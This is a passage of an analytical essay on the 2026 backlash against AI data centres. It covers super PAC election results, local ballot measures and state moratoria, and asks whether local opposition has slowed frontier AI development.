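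Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, had offered an explanation in June. She argued that Fairshake succeeded in 2024 because few voters care about cryptocurrency, and that Leading the Future failed because many are starting to care about AI. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, but the November results give it less support than one might expect, because cryptocurrency money did badly too. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, including Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. If interest in AI were the main reason for Leading the Future's losses, Fairshake should have done better. (The comparison isn't perfect, since Brown also campaigned against data centres.)

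Primaries are a better test because all the candidates belong to the same party. But the New York primary was the only one where both networks spent large sums, and its top two candidates agreed on most of AI policy. Researchers could also compare how far votes shifted in similar districts with and without spending by AI super PACs, but that evidence would be doubtful because the super PACs choose where to spend.

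### Forty-one local votes

Party loyalties matter less when people vote on a data centre instead of a candidate. On 3 November, voters took the more restrictive side in all but one of 41 local measures about data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other towns banned data centres outright, while others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory. A community in Wisconsin decided to require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

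Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, listed at least five Ohio towns where more than 70% of voters supported restrictions on data centres. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters had approved a permanent ban earlier in the year.

Places that hold local votes on data centres are probably more hostile to them than average, because somebody there cared enough to get the question on the ballot. But polls suggest that most people elsewhere share this opposition. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. In a June Heatmap Pro poll, cited in *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes.

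State governments have also started to act. New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies use, pausing permits for one year, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine's House had earlier come within one vote of making that state the first, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, also wants a pause. By August, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, and more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions.

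### Organisers and majorities

Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups at the end of March 2026, up from 396 three months earlier. If each had 100 active members, about one American in 4,000 would belong to one. These groups are therefore activist minorities, but unlike the ones that wrote California's first AI bill, they often put the question to a local vote. The organisers chose where to hold the votes and what they would be about, and large majorities then decided the results in their favour.

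Olson's theory helps explain why data centres attract so many organisers. A family that expects its house to lose $50,000 in value has a strong reason to spend an evening at a zoning hearing. People who live near a site are also few enough to know each other.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP have supported a coalition of about 500 groups against unrestricted data centre construction. Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national opponents of data centres, but Rogelberg reports that experts see little evidence of this. Opposition also crosses party lines. In Republican-controlled South Carolina, Republican legislators proposed a bill to restrict tax breaks for data centres.

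The industry has also paid for organising. Build American AI spent heavily in Ohio before the election, according to Ruddock, but data centre restrictions passed in all 21 local votes there.

### Power bills, water and noise

Most of the opposition to data centres is about the buildings, and many of the objections would apply equally to other industrial sites, such as an aluminium smelter. Trapnell reports that voters worry about electricity, water and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local utilities. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Republican opponents also mention secrecy, property values and the changing character of rural areas.

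Some people do object to the technology. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much the public despises both data centre construction and AI systems that might take people's jobs or kill them. Someone who fears losing her job to AI can't vote on a training run, so she might use a local vote on a data centre, if she has one, to register that fear. The ballot results can't show how many people did this, because the measures covered only buildings, power use and permits.

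Politicians also treat data centres and frontier AI as separate issues. Bores wrote a law on the safety of frontier models but did not support a moratorium on data centres, while Lasher supported both. In Michigan, the new Democratic senator, Abdul El-Sayed, connected data centres to the cost of living. Opposing data centres isn't always necessary to win. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, won his primary in June without opposing O'Leary's project, although his challenger tried to make it a central issue.

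Pennsylvania may provide a better test of why people oppose data centres. Its new law requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get local governments' consent. If people mainly mind higher bills, opposition should fall where such rules protect them. If it stays just as strong, dislike of AI would be a more likely explanation.

### Has the opposition slowed frontier AI?

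Data Center Watch counted at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. This roughly matched its count for all of 2025. 10a Labs, an AI security company, runs the tracker and sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has some incentive to make the opposition look important.

The tracker's headline figure also combines projects that opponents stopped with ones they only postponed. Its first report, in 2025, listed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the same proportions applied in early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion, but the proportions may well have changed.

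Blocking a project may not reduce its developer's computing power, because companies often apply in several places when they need only one site. If a company applies in three counties and two refuse, a tracker could count two blocked projects even though the company builds its data centre in the third on time.

Local opponents would have to win almost everywhere to stop a training run. If each county has a 90% chance of refusing a data centre and counties decide independently, a developer that asks 20 counties still has an 88% chance that at least one will accept. In practice, campaigners learn from successful campaigns nearby, so the decisions are not independent and all 20 counties are more likely to refuse.

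Delays can do more damage, but their effect is limited if they stay the same length. Suppose a developer's computing power would double every year, and opponents delay each new site by three months. The developer then reaches each level of computing power three months late, and always has about 84% of what it would otherwise have had. It falls further behind only if the delays get longer.

Some delays don't affect when a data centre opens because the project is already waiting for something else. Rogelberg notes that data centres also need regulatory approval and connections to an ageing electrical grid. If a site must wait two years for electricity, a six-month zoning dispute during that time doesn't postpone its opening.

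Companies' spending suggests that any slowdown from local opposition has been modest so far. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment. Anthropic disclosed its large computing commitments after two years of growing local opposition. OpenAI paused some of its training in August because of its models' hacking abilities, not because it lacked a site.

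But this evidence is indirect. A developer that is short of computing power could release just as many models but train each one less, and outsiders might not notice. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to follow each blocked project and check whether its developer built the same capacity elsewhere, how much later, and whether that capacity was for training frontier models or for ordinary cloud services.

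State restrictions could have a much larger effect than local ones, because they rule out many sites at once. Texas has halted new grid connections for data centres until its grid operator completes an audit. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause data-centre construction across her state, which has become one of the main places to build. Developers could still go to other states or abroad. A national moratorium would rule out every American site. Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills for one, but these face the same obstacles as the other AI bills that Congress has yet to pass.
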